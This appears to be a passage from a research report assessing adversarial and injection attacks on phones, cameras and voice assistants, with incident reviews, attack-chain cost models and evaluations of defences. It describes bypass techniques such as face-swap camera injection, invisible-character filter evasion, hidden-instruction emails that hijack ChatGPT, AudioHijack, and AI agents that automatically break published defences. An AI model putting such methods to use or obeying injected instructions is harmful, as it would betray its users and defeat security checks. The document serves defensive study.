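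A real system also has more parts than the model in a typical paper. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the first ones block bulk attempts. It doesn't give the sender an immediate verdict, so an attacker can't easily learn from each try. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks worked less well against commercial cloud services than published success rates suggested. IEEE Computer Society's *AdvML* (2025) summarises an argument by Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti that most research uses testbeds far removed from real conditions.

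These points apply well to an assistant that runs on a company's servers, but less well to a model inside a phone or camera, which an attacker can copy and study without the company noticing.

An input altered by trial and error is still an adversarial example, even if nobody computed a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat, which is much the same strategy as a gradient attack. Agyemang and colleagues used an even simpler method on Apple's filter for text messages in Indian English. They inserted invisible characters between the letters, and the filter changed its classification of 13 of 20 messages.

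Attackers often don't need to alter anything. The Apple filters that Agyemang and colleagues tested labelled eight or nine out of ten unaltered phishing messages as ordinary transactional messages, probably because the filters target advertising rather than fraud.

Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting intruders on computer networks, repeated that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. Apruzzese and colleagues were more cautious than their title. They end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

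The argument that attackers have easier methods available could also weaken over time. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies fix only their ordinary security problems, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest ones left.

### Fraud with stolen and swapped faces

In China, criminals defeated a face recognition check that a government tax office used to validate invoices. According to Raff and colleagues, who cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, the criminals stole photographs of other people, used deepfake software to make the faces seem responsive, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The attack required no perturbation computed against the matcher, just as holding a printed photo up to a phone requires none.

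The fraud is one of eight cases that Raff and colleagues reviewed, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is the only one in which criminals made money. The others include academic experiments, weaknesses that researchers reported to the companies concerned, and a dispute between Google and Microsoft over copied search results.

Criminals now sell tools for passing the checks that banks and other financial companies use to confirm a new customer's identity. These checks often compare a selfie with an identity document. According to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), attackers usually prepare a stolen or generated document, swap its face onto live or recorded video, and feed the result into the check in place of the camera image. dbugs' *Sale of a Tool for Bypassing KYC Authentication* (2026) records an advertisement for such a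 tool at $500 a month, or $5,000 for the source code. It names four identity-check companies as targets, but the claim that the tool works against them is the seller's own.

Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* links these tools to money launderers, who use them to access bank accounts. Another tool, JINKUSU CAM, appears to manipulate video during a live check, according to Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof*. A face swap is meant to make one face look like another, which differs from searching for a pattern that exploits a particular matcher. None of these reports describes such a search.

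### The Android camera toolkit

In August 2026, Cybernews described an Android toolkit that replaces the phone's camera feed (Okunytė, 2026, *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks*). It works below the level of the app, so the app receives what looks like an ordinary camera image. ID Tech's *Researchers Detail an Android Toolkit That Feeds Fake Video* (2026) adds that the toolkit can control the two cameras' feeds separately, showing an identity document on the rear camera and a face video on the front one. The toolkit also imitates normal camera movement and timing, and can change what the phone reports about its model, location and security.

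The toolkit carries out an injection attack, and its known parts include no perturbation computed against a matcher or a liveness detector. Cybernews found no evidence that any identity-check company had accepted a false identity through it, and thought few people might have used it. The attacker needs a heavily modified phone, but can then use it against many services. The toolkit runs on the attacker's own phone, so it cannot be used to unlock a victim's phone.

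Injection would nonetheless remove one of the main obstacles to adversarial examples, because printing and camera lenses would no longer distort the pattern. The app would receive the altered pixels almost as the attacker computed them, so the high success rates from experiments on image files would become relevant to a real check. Sun and colleagues showed that liveness models could be extracted from apps, so an attacker could in principle compute a perturbation against the same model that checks the video. Companies that also run checks on their own servers would be harder to fool. No one has reported a criminal combining the two techniques, perhaps because ordinary face swaps work well enough.

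In November 2026, Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo presented the results of eight months of tests on eight banking and finance apps and five software kits for biometric checks. Laskov (2026), in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it*, reports that every app and kit was vulnerable to at least one bypass technique. These were researchers' demonstrations, not crimes, and the result doesn't show how often each technique worked.

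### Broadcasts that set off smart speakers

Television has triggered voice assistants by accident. In June 2014, an actor in a Microsoft advertisement spoke a command to an Xbox, and viewers' consoles responded. In January 2017, a news presenter repeated the words of a child who had ordered a doll's house through Alexa, and the broadcast set off orders on viewers' devices.

In both cases, the devices recognised ordinary speech correctly but couldn't detect that it came from a television. Nobody had computed a perturbation or meant any harm. Both incidents are old, and assistants have changed since, but the Echo tested with cloned voices in 2026 could still make purchases without a voice check.

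The incidents show how many homes one recording can reach. A command hidden in a broadcast could work on only one device in 1,000 and still trigger 1,000 devices if a million were listening. A low success rate in the laboratory is therefore less reassuring for a broadcast attack than for a face attack on a single stolen phone. However, a broadcast leaves a public recording that investigators can examine, and a thousand complaints on the same evening would be hard to miss.

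### False entries and missing ones

Databases of AI incidents include events that harmed nobody. The OECD's monitor, for example, lists the AudioHijack research as an "AI Incident". The monitor's AI-generated explanation first says that the attack directly led to harm, then that the harm is "realized or highly plausible". The research was a demonstration, and no user lost any data. The monitor's hazard category would have suited it better. The entry carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view, but a program that counts entries would still count it as harm to consumers.

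Attacks that never enter the records are harder to count. A thief who unlocks a stolen phone with adversarial eyeglass frames leaves the same trace as the owner would, a successful unlock. The owner knows the phone is gone, but not how the thief got in. Evading a camera is even less visible, because one that fails to detect a burglar sends no alert. A company may find out more from its servers, as Google could when researchers took over Gemini through notifications, but it decides what to publish.

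A made-up example shows how little an empty database proves. Suppose 1,000 adversarial attacks on consumer devices succeed in a year. Victims notice 5% of them, investigators trace a fifth of those to an altered input, and a tenth of those reach a public database. The expected number of entries is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1

There would be a 37% chance of no entries. With 100,000 attacks, the same assumptions would give about 100 entries. The absence of cases is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread use, but poor evidence against a few careful attacks on specific people.

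The records also capture some crimes better than others. A bank or tax office that loses millions has the money and motive to investigate, but the police are unlikely to analyse the face matcher in one stolen phone. This may partly explain why the known cases are mostly financial fraud.

Inconsistent labels add to the problem, because one company may record an attack as a deepfake while another records the same kind of attack as an injection attack. In September 2026, the identity-check company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a taxonomy to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud, as Singal (2026) reports in *Beyond 'deepfake'*. Better labels would make the counts easier to compare, but they wouldn't show whether someone had computed a perturbation. An investigator would need the image or sound that the device received to determine that, and there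 is little reason for a phone to be designed to store the image of a face it has accepted.

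## Analysis of attack chains

Incident records contain almost no adversarial examples, and testers have tried only a few attacks on a few products. Security analysts can still assess untested attacks by listing every step an attacker would have to complete, from choosing a victim to profiting from the result, and asking which is hardest. This method relies on argument rather than measurement. Analysts can use it to rule out an attack if no realistic attacker could complete one of the steps, or to find an easier way to achieve the same goal.

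Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, introduced a systematic way to analyze attacks, and argued that "security" means little until someone asks "Secure from whom?" The textbook chapter *Attack Trees* (2014) quotes his definition, which puts the attacker's goal at the root of the tree and the different ways of reaching it at the leaves. An attack chain is a single route through the tree. The analyst adds up the costs of the steps in each route, and a sensible attacker takes the cheapest route that works.

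An adversarial example attack on a consumer device usually has seven stages. The attacker chooses a target, obtains its model or a surrogate, and collects data about the victim, such as photographs. They compute the perturbation and deliver it to the sensor. The altered input then has to pass the device's other checks, such as liveness detection. Finally, the attacker has to turn the model's wrong output into something they want, such as money or someone's messages.

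Experiments on image files test only the computation stage of an attack chain, while laboratory trials also test delivery. Tseng and colleagues discuss potential attack chains in their 2025 article. Their search method belongs to the computation stage, so its 96.2% success rate applies only to that stage. If the whole chain worked 5% of the time, a perfect search method would raise that to only 5.2%.

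An attacker can also bypass the model. In 2020, Trend Micro described a face recognition terminal that let anyone with access to its USB port copy the photographs of registered users. Another terminal exchanged data with its server without encryption.

### The MITRE ATLAS catalogue

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, the most detailed public list of steps in attacks on AI systems. The list is based on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security teams. The July 2026 release sorts attackers' techniques into 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance, attack staging and impact (full data in MITRE, 2026).

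Each technique has a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a new filter that lets users sort techniques by this rating. These are the ratings most relevant to phones, cameras and assistants:

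| Technique in ATLAS | What the attacker does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| White-Box Optimization | Computes the perturbation on the target model | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Transfer | Computes it on a surrogate | Demonstrated |
| Manual Modification | Alters the input by hand, using trial and error | Realized |
| Physical Countermeasures | Makes or buys printed patterns, disguises or tools that disturb a sensor | Demonstrated |
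| Indirect Prompt Injection | Hides instructions in material the model will process | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Makes an assistant use its connected tools | Demonstrated |

ATLAS rates the broader category that contains the first three techniques as "Realized", apparently because of manual modification, so someone who looked only at the category might conclude that criminals already compute perturbations. Ratings can also be too low. ATLAS rates phishing with deepfakes as only "Feasible", although the same entry lists real frauds, including one that reportedly cost an engineering firm $25 million.

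ATLAS also breaks past attacks into ordered steps. In a 2020 exercise, MITRE's team attacked a commercial face identification service. They gained access through a valid account and queried the service to learn which people it could identify. They trained a surrogate model on public data, used expectation over transformation to optimise a patch, printed it and placed it in the physical environment. The service made the misidentifications they wanted. The entry gives no success rate, and the chain ends at the misidentification, before any attacker benefits from it.

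The same catalogue divides the Chinese tax-office fraud into eight steps. The criminals got identity details and photographs from an online black market, registered accounts in the victims' names, and acquired cheap customised phones, deepfake software and a virtual camera app. They then fed the deepfake video into the face check and sent out the invoices. In half of the steps, they acquired things that other people had already made. SecurityBrief describes a newer ATLAS case study in which the attack also replaces the camera feed, which removes some of the protection provided by trusted phone hardware.

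In an even simpler fraud, a man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California, using forged driving licences that carried stolen identities and photographs of himself in wigs. His selfies matched the licences, and some of the claims went ahead. The matcher was correct that the faces matched, because he had replaced the reference photograph instead of altering the new image, as an adversarial example does.

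### Unlocking a stolen phone

A thief who wants to unlock a phone by wearing a computed pattern needs good photographs of the owner and either a copy of the phone's face matcher or a similar surrogate model. The thief also needs time to compute, print and adjust the pattern. Because the owner will soon notice the phone is missing and can usually lock it remotely, the thief has to prepare before the theft.

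The chain suits an attacker who has picked a particular victim, such as a jealous partner who would already have plenty of photographs, not a pickpocket who steals from strangers. But a partner can watch the owner enter the passcode, which is easier and gives more control over the phone than a face does. A printed photograph is another easy option on phones that accept one. Phones that measure depth resist both printed photographs and printed patterns.

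If the attacker borrows the phone overnight and fails to unlock it, the owner may notice only that it asks for the passcode in the morning. A successful attempt may leave no visible sign.

The chance of success depends on more than the strength of the pattern. The following numbers are invented. Each time the attacker tries, there is a 30% chance that the matcher accepts the face and a 10% chance that the face passes liveness detection. If the two checks are independent, one try succeeds 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the time. The phone allows five tries. If these are also independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

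1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵ ≈ 14%

However, the attacker may be presenting the same artefact to the same software five times. If every try ends the same way, the other four tries add nothing and the chance remains 3%. There are also cases in between:

| What can change between tries | Calculation | Chance of unlocking the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 1 − 0.97⁵ | 14% |
| Only the liveness result | 0.3 × (1 − 0.9⁵) | 12% |
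| Only the match | 0.1 × (1 − 0.7⁵) | 8% |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.1 | 3% |

On a second attempt, a slight turn of the head might push a borderline match over the threshold, but a liveness detector that rejected a piece of paper for being flat will probably reject it again. The attacker could bring five different patterns, but they may all fail for the same reason if they were computed on the same surrogate model.

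The two checks may not be independent either. A larger pattern could improve the match but make the face look less alive. A single try would succeed 10% of the time if every pattern that passes liveness detection also matched, and never if none of them did. Measuring each check separately can't determine the combined success rate, so a tester has to run them together.

In this example, liveness detection is the bigger obstacle. Always passing the face match would raise the chance of a single attempt succeeding from 3% to 10%, while always passing liveness detection would raise it to 30%.

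### Hiding from a home camera

A burglar who wants to avoid a home camera needs a pattern that hides people from the camera's detector. They don't need photographs of the victim, because the aim is dodging, not impersonation. They can buy the same camera and test the pattern at home, but the light and distance at the victim's house may be different.

If the pattern on the burglar's clothes works, the owner gets no alert and discovers the burglary when they come home. Some cameras record continuously or whenever something moves, so the burglar may still appear in the video. The pattern also makes the clothes easy for a neighbour to remember.

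A hood and scarf already hide the burglar's face, so the pattern's only added benefit is preventing the alert. The size of that benefit depends on how often owners respond to alerts in time to interrupt a burglary. If 10% of them do, which is again an invented figure, a pattern that always works would lower the burglar's risk of interruption from 10% to zero, and one that works half the time would lower it to 5%. Approaching from a side that the camera doesn't cover would also lower the risk to zero, at no cost.

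A former partner or dismissed carer may have more reason to avoid face recognition, because the camera might still identify them by name. Covering their face with a scarf would often be enough for them too.

### Steering a voice assistant with altered media

An attacker who alters a recording to control an assistant can target a model without choosing a particular victim. They compute the perturbation, using the model's audio encoder if it is public, then put the recording online and wait for people to give it to their assistants. For the attack to work, the perturbation has to survive any compression by the website, and the assistant must have a tool worth abusing and use it without asking the user first.

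The user might notice extra echo in the recording, an odd answer, or an email they didn't write. A request for confirmation would give them a chance to stop the attack. But MITRE notes that an assistant can trigger actions in other apps through special links, which may bypass the usual confirmation.

Playing the recording aloud to a smart speaker is harder because of the wake word and the room's acoustics. *SoK: Comprehensive Security Overview, Challenges, and Future Directions of Voice-Controlled Systems* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures such attacks by their success rate and maximum distance, and gives unlocking doors as an example of the harm. It assumes that the attacker may own the same model of device, and that the device's operating system and communications are secure. The second assumption makes sense in a study of voice attacks, but it excludes ordinary hacking, which may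 be easier.

Hidden text is also easier to produce, since it requires no gradients. ATLAS includes a 2025 exercise in which researchers from the security company Radware sent an email with concealed instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. The user never opened the email, but when they later asked for help with their inbox, ChatGPT read the email and followed the instructions. The researchers also showed that the assistant could send the same instructions to the victim's contacts, whose assistants might then follow them. Altered sound might still appeal to an attacker if the assistant's maker filters incoming text, because an audio-language model produces no transcript for the filter to check.

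### Costs and scale

lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, quotes a simple economic model of an attack by Carlini and colleagues. Its value is the profit per exploit times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and developing the exploit. To compare a phone with an assistant, it helps to separate out what the attacker spends on each victim:

value = n(pg − v) − F

Here n is the number of victims the attacker tries, p the chance of success with each, g the gain from a success, v the extra cost per victim and F the one-off cost of preparation. All the figures in this table are invented, except that the 14% comes from the invented example above:

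| | Computed pattern for a phone | Altered recording for assistants |
|---|---|---|
| One-off preparation, F | $3,000 | $20,000 |
| Extra cost per victim, v | $300 | $0 |
| Chance of success, p | 14% | 1% |
| Gain from a success, g | $300 | $300 |
| Expected result per victim, pg − v | −$258 | +$3 |

The attacker with the pattern loses $258 on every phone, so attacking more phones increases the loss. They need new photographs and a new pattern for each owner, and must get hold of each phone. The attacker with the recording succeeds far less often but pays nothing extra per victim, and makes a profit once the recording has reached about 6,700 assistants. The camera attack is an intermediate case because a burglar could wear the same shirt at many houses but would have to visit each one.

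These costs depend on who the attacker is. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* makes this point about an attack tree that assumes the attacker hires people for every task, although a skilled attacker might do the work alone. If $250 of the $300 cost per phone is labour, an attacker who works for free would lose only $8 per phone. The gain can matter even more. If a phone gives access to $50,000, a 14% chance of unlocking it would make the pattern worth making for that one victim.

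According to ATLAS, an attacker may verify an attack once and then use it against many devices that run copies of the same model. The results for different victims therefore depend on each other. If an adversarial recording has a 1% success rate against voice assistants, it could work on one assistant in 100, or it could have a 1% chance of working on all of them. With 10,000 assistants, both cases give an average of 100 successes, but in the second the attacker gets either 10,000 or none.

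### Unmeasured probabilities and unknown motives

Attack trees and chains organise estimates but don't supply them. Nobody has published the chance that a computed pattern passes liveness detection on a particular current phone. In the reflected-face trial described earlier, liveness detectors accepted at least 80% of the frames at full reflection. Replacing the invented 10% with 80% raises the chance of unlocking the phone in five independent tries from 14% to 75%.

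Errors in the estimates for each stage also multiply along a chain. If five stages each have a 40% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds about 1% of the time. If the true chance per stage is 20%, the chain succeeds about one time in 3,000, and if it is 80%, about one time in three. An analyst whose estimate for every stage could be off by a factor of two therefore knows very little about the chain's overall chance of success. Comparing attack routes is often more reliable, because it may require only a rough idea of which is easier.

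The analyst may also miss a route. Schneier observed that attackers often break systems in ways the designers never imagined. An attack tree drawn for smart speakers before 2019 would probably not have included a laser aimed at the microphone.

Attackers' motives are just as hard to infer from a diagram. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) argued that computer vision has no real adversaries, with a few exceptions such as financial fraud with deepfakes, while malware authors have an obvious reason to evade detection. Face unlock is another exception, since people steal phones and want to open them. But most thieves want whatever they can sell, and Apruzzese and colleagues found that attackers in other fields prefer simple tactics. A purely financial calculation would also miss a stalker who might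 spend weeks on one person's phone for no financial gain.

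## Trials of defences

An attacker who buys the same phone as the victim can study its defences as well as its face matcher. A defence therefore has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how it works. Many published defences looked strong only because their developers tested them against attacks designed without that knowledge.

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest of eight levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent fails, although the network may be as fragile as before. An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's output but ignores it when computing the gradient, which makes the gradient useful again. If the defence adds random noise instead, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

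*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences failed under later analysis. Some researchers broke between eight and thirteen of them in a single paper, because breaking just one no longer counts as a research contribution.

Defences against prompt injection have had similar problems. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a classifier built to recognise injected instructions. PIGuard blocked every attack in a fixed set, but 28% of attacks succeeded once they could adapt.

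### AI agents that break defences

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert's time for each defence. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work. They searched about 600,000 papers for defences of image classifiers, got 51 implementations to run, and added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent received the code and 1,000 images, which it had to alter within a fixed limit so that the defended model misclassified them.

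It first wrote a program that ran the defended model on an image, then made the program differentiable so that it could compute gradients. Next, it tried a single step of the fast gradient sign method to check that the gradient was useful, and finally it extended this to many steps. A defence counted as broken if the model's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

The best single agent in the first version of the study broke 11 of the 51 real defences. It completed the first step for 31 defences, the second for 22 and the third for 13, so half of its 40 failures came from trouble running the code and are not evidence that the defences work. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. In the conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Current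 models are much better at programming, so agents today would probably break more than 37% of the real defences.

Agents have since begun to invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they started with more than 30 published algorithms and developed one that succeeded every time against a language model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants read the code of three other defences against prompt injection and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. A device maker can now run such tests cheaply before selling a product, but so can an attacker who has extracted the software.

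### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which mixes altered inputs into the training data, is the most widely studied defence. It combines the attacker's optimisation problem with the developer's:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds the worst allowed perturbation for each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the model's errors on the perturbed images. For a face matcher, the inner step would alter photographs so that the model matches different people or fails to match photographs of the same person.

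RobustBench, the standard benchmark, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its maintainers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, because a defence can be tuned to survive AutoAttack. Its best-known leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value in an image by up to 8/255 of its range.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest robust accuracy on that list is 75.28%. After more than a decade of research on a simple task, the model still misreads about a quarter of the pictures under attack. However, the attack only has to produce some wrong label, which is easier than impersonating a particular person.

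The record-holding model uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a modification made after adversarial training. MeanSparse measures the average value and usual spread of each feature channel in the network, then blocks small variations around that average. This prevents an attacker from making many slight changes there that add up.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The record-holding robust model gets 93.6% of them right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5%. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where the two had exactly the same architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

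The comparison by Raff and colleagues shows how much harm attacks would have to do to justify using the record model. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the ordinary model falls for all of them. Over 10,000 inputs, the record model would make about 590 more ordinary mistakes and stop an average of 0.75 attacks. It would be worth using only if a successful attack did about 780 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That could be true of a phone, where an ordinary mistake usually means only typing a passcode. However, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to how many owners a robust face matcher would reject.

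Training takes a lot of computation because the developer has to attack every image while the model learns. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported that with the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as normal. Their best model reached 74%, a record at the time, after training on 300 million artificial images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

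Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computation developers used. People in a small trial also scored about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer looked like their original class. About 90% is therefore the right benchmark for the record, rather than 100%.

After the manufacturer has paid to train a robust network, the phone has to run it. This takes no more computation than running an ordinary network of the same size, but larger networks tend to be more robust. The largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues used to study the effect of size was designed for pictures only 32 pixels wide, yet it had 316 million parameters, which would take up 316 megabytes at one byte each.

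### Training at several strengths

In their 2020 proposal for smart devices, Song and colleagues trained a model on perturbations of several strengths. Each added strength increases the training time and design cost, so they had to choose a few that worked well together.

*MAT* (2017), an earlier technical paper on the method, explains how the developer uses the random walk to make this choice. The developer first trains at one strength at a time and measures the model's accuracy on a separate set of images over the whole range of strengths. These accuracies determine how likely the walk is to move from one strength to another. The program simulates many walks to estimate the accuracy of different combinations, with a penalty for each extra strength, and keeps the combination with the best estimate.

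The narrow protection that Song and colleagues wanted to fix may come partly from the attack used in training. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so training with it at a single strength rarely includes smaller changes. Projected gradient descent can change each pixel by any amount up to ε, so a model trained against it at the largest strength should also resist weaker attacks. Modern adversarial training therefore already does some of what the multi-strength method was meant to do.

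Song and colleagues also analysed hardware requirements and the loss from quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model fits on a small device. A manufacturer may test a robust phone model at full precision and then ship the quantised version, so an adaptive test should attack the quantised version.

### Certified methods

A certified method proves that no perturbation within a given limit can change the model's answer. Later attacks cannot overturn this proof, but it does not cover larger perturbations.

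The proof is easy for the linear model described earlier, because its weights determine the largest possible change in the score. For the example face image, that change was 1.48. If an image's score is more than 1.48 from the point where the model's answer changes, no perturbation of that strength can change the answer. Similar limits exist for deep networks, but they are often too loose to be useful because errors build up from layer to layer.

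Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. The device makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the answer that the network gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives that answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

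Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. This covers a change of 1/255 in every value of the same face image, which has a length of 0.76, but not a change of 2/255, which has a length of 1.52.

Printed spectacles far exceed this limit. If large frames cover 10% of the image and change each value there by 0.3, the perturbation has a length of about 18. A larger σ would extend the guarantee, but the noise needed to cover such a perturbation would also hide the face.

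The device also has to estimate p from a sample. Even if every noisy copy gives the same answer, it needs 688 copies to show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. A phone would have to run its face matcher 688 times for one unlock. Certification is more practical for a small model, or for a server-side check that can take several seconds.

### Detecting altered speech

A detector leaves the recognition model unchanged and tries to reject suspicious inputs. *FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for speaker recognition that relies on adversarial recordings often being fragile. A small distortion that barely affects genuine speech can spoil the computed perturbation in an adversarial recording and sharply lower the recording's score.

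FraudWhistler makes eight distorted versions of each recording. It adds noise at two levels, reduces the sound's precision at two levels, adds echo, compresses the file, removes short stretches and removes some frequencies. The speaker recogniser scores every version, and FraudWhistler calculates how far each score differs from the original recording's score. A small classifier then decides whether the pattern of differences looks normal. It is trained only on genuine speech, so it does not need examples of attacks.

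Wang and colleagues tested this on three tasks, with 500 attacks and 300 genuine recordings for each:

| Task | Genuine speech accepted | Attacks flagged | Attacks flagged or unsuccessful anyway | Attacks unsuccessful without the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify one speaker | 94.3% | 87.8% | 97.6% | 16.6% |
| Identify a speaker from a fixed group | 94.3% | 86.2% | 100% | 23.4% |
| Identify a speaker who may be outside the group | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.4% | 17.2% |

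The headline accuracy of 98.7% is the average of the fourth column, so it includes attacks that FraudWhistler missed but that failed to fool the recogniser. That is a reasonable measure of security, but FraudWhistler itself flagged only 86% to 94% of attacks.

The defence also rejected about 6% to 7% of genuine speech. Someone who spoke to a device ten times a day would have to repeat a request roughly every other day. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the version that verifies one speaker would reject about 570 genuine requests for each attack it faced.

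The system also worked when the researchers played the attacks through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. At least 96% of the attacks failed or were flagged across the devices tested. In a room with 60 decibels of background noise, at least 95% failed even without the detector.

The adaptive attacker in the study knows all the distortions and computes a perturbation that survives them:

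minimise L(x + δ, t) + Σ cᵢ L(vᵢ(x + δ), t)

Here t is the speaker to be impersonated, vᵢ is one kind of distortion and cᵢ sets its weight. This attack made some distortions useless. After smoothing, for example, adaptive recordings kept their scores better than genuine ones did. White noise remained the most effective, perhaps because the attacker cannot predict it exactly.

With a large enough perturbation, about 75% of adaptive attacks succeeded. The detector, FraudWhistler, sometimes scored below its reported worst case of 84% accuracy. That figure comes from the point at which 31 volunteers could recognise altered recordings as accurately as FraudWhistler could, and Wang and colleagues assume that people would notice anything louder. The assumption is reasonable if someone is listening, but a thief alone with a stolen phone can make as much noise as the attack needs.

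### Detecting a hijacked assistant

Chen and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack, an attack that alters sound to make an audio-language model begin its answer with words the attacker chose. They first gave the model a warning with examples of normal and malicious recordings, which lowered the success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most of the attacker's aims. Wording can help in other settings, such as text-based agents. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports that adding one paragraph about where information came from reduced successful attacks on these agents from 110 in 270 to 70 in 270.

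Chen and colleagues also had the audio model check whether its own answer matched the user's request. This check detected 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of normal recordings. It almost never detected attacks that made the model refuse a request or reply that it couldn't hear, because such answers look harmless.

WaveGuard, an older detector that compares a model's output before and after distorting the sound, also worked poorly, performing only slightly better than guessing. AudioHijack disguises its perturbation as echo, which the distortions did not remove well. A defence that works against one kind of altered sound may therefore fail against another.

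The most successful detector examined the model's attention, since a hijacked model attends unusually closely to the recording and little to the user's request. It found 93% of the attacks (recall), and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks (precision).

A detector's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, depends on how common attacks are. If the test contained equal numbers of normal and altered recordings, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2%. With one altered recording in 1,000, the same detector's precision would be about 5%. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that most published security evaluations leave out the false-alarm rate.

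Chen and colleagues then weakened the part of the attack that attracts the model's attention. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. They changed only one setting, and an attacker who included the detector in the optimisation might do better, so even a recall of 0.69 may be too optimistic.

### Sensors and liveness detection

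Defences outside the recognition model can force an attacker to solve a different problem. For example, a printed pattern that fools face recognition in ordinary photographs should have little effect on Face ID's depth map.

The trials with printed spectacles, forehead patches and painted faces tested face matching on ordinary camera images, so they don't show how much protection depth sensing adds. The physical argument for it is good, but it doesn't give an attack success rate. A useful trial would let attackers shape a three-dimensional object and compute its effect on both the depth and infrared images.

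There are measurements for liveness detection, but the reflected-face trial and the Which? photograph tests mainly show that many of these checks are weak.

Many liveness detectors are neural networks, so an attacker with a copy of one can attack it and the matcher together, much as the adaptive attack on FraudWhistler handled several distortions at once. A separate sensor makes this harder because the two models receive different physical signals. A second model that uses the same colour image as the matcher offers less protection.

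### Attempt limits and encrypted models

Limiting attempts is simple and very effective against attacks that rely on the phone's responses. If the phone asks for the passcode after every five failures, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would require about 200 correct passcode entries, and anyone who can enter the passcode doesn't need the attack. The owner rarely reaches the limit. If the phone rejected the owner one time in twenty and the failures were independent, all five attempts would fail in about one of every 3.2 million sets of five. In practice, poor light or a scarf can make several attempts fail together.

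Jain and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker against language-model agents. An AI attacker succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in its first round and 7.9% to 16.8% of the time within 15 rounds. The attacker could learn from earlier answers, but repetition alone may explain part of the increase, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. The result shows why a success rate for one attempt can be misleading when a product allows many, although these agents are very different from a face matcher.

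Limiting the number of attempts doesn't stop an attacker who prepares the input on a copy of the model, and Sun and colleagues showed that encrypting the model often fails to prevent copying. A model should be harder to copy if the phone decrypts it only inside an isolated processor. Even then, the attacker can prepare the input on a surrogate model, so encryption protects best when adversarial examples transfer poorly between models.

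### Confirmation before sensitive actions

Asking the user to confirm an action limits what happens after a model makes a mistake. AudioHijack's calendar-and-email attack succeeded least often on Voxtral-Mini (59% of trials), the model that often asked the user before sending anything.

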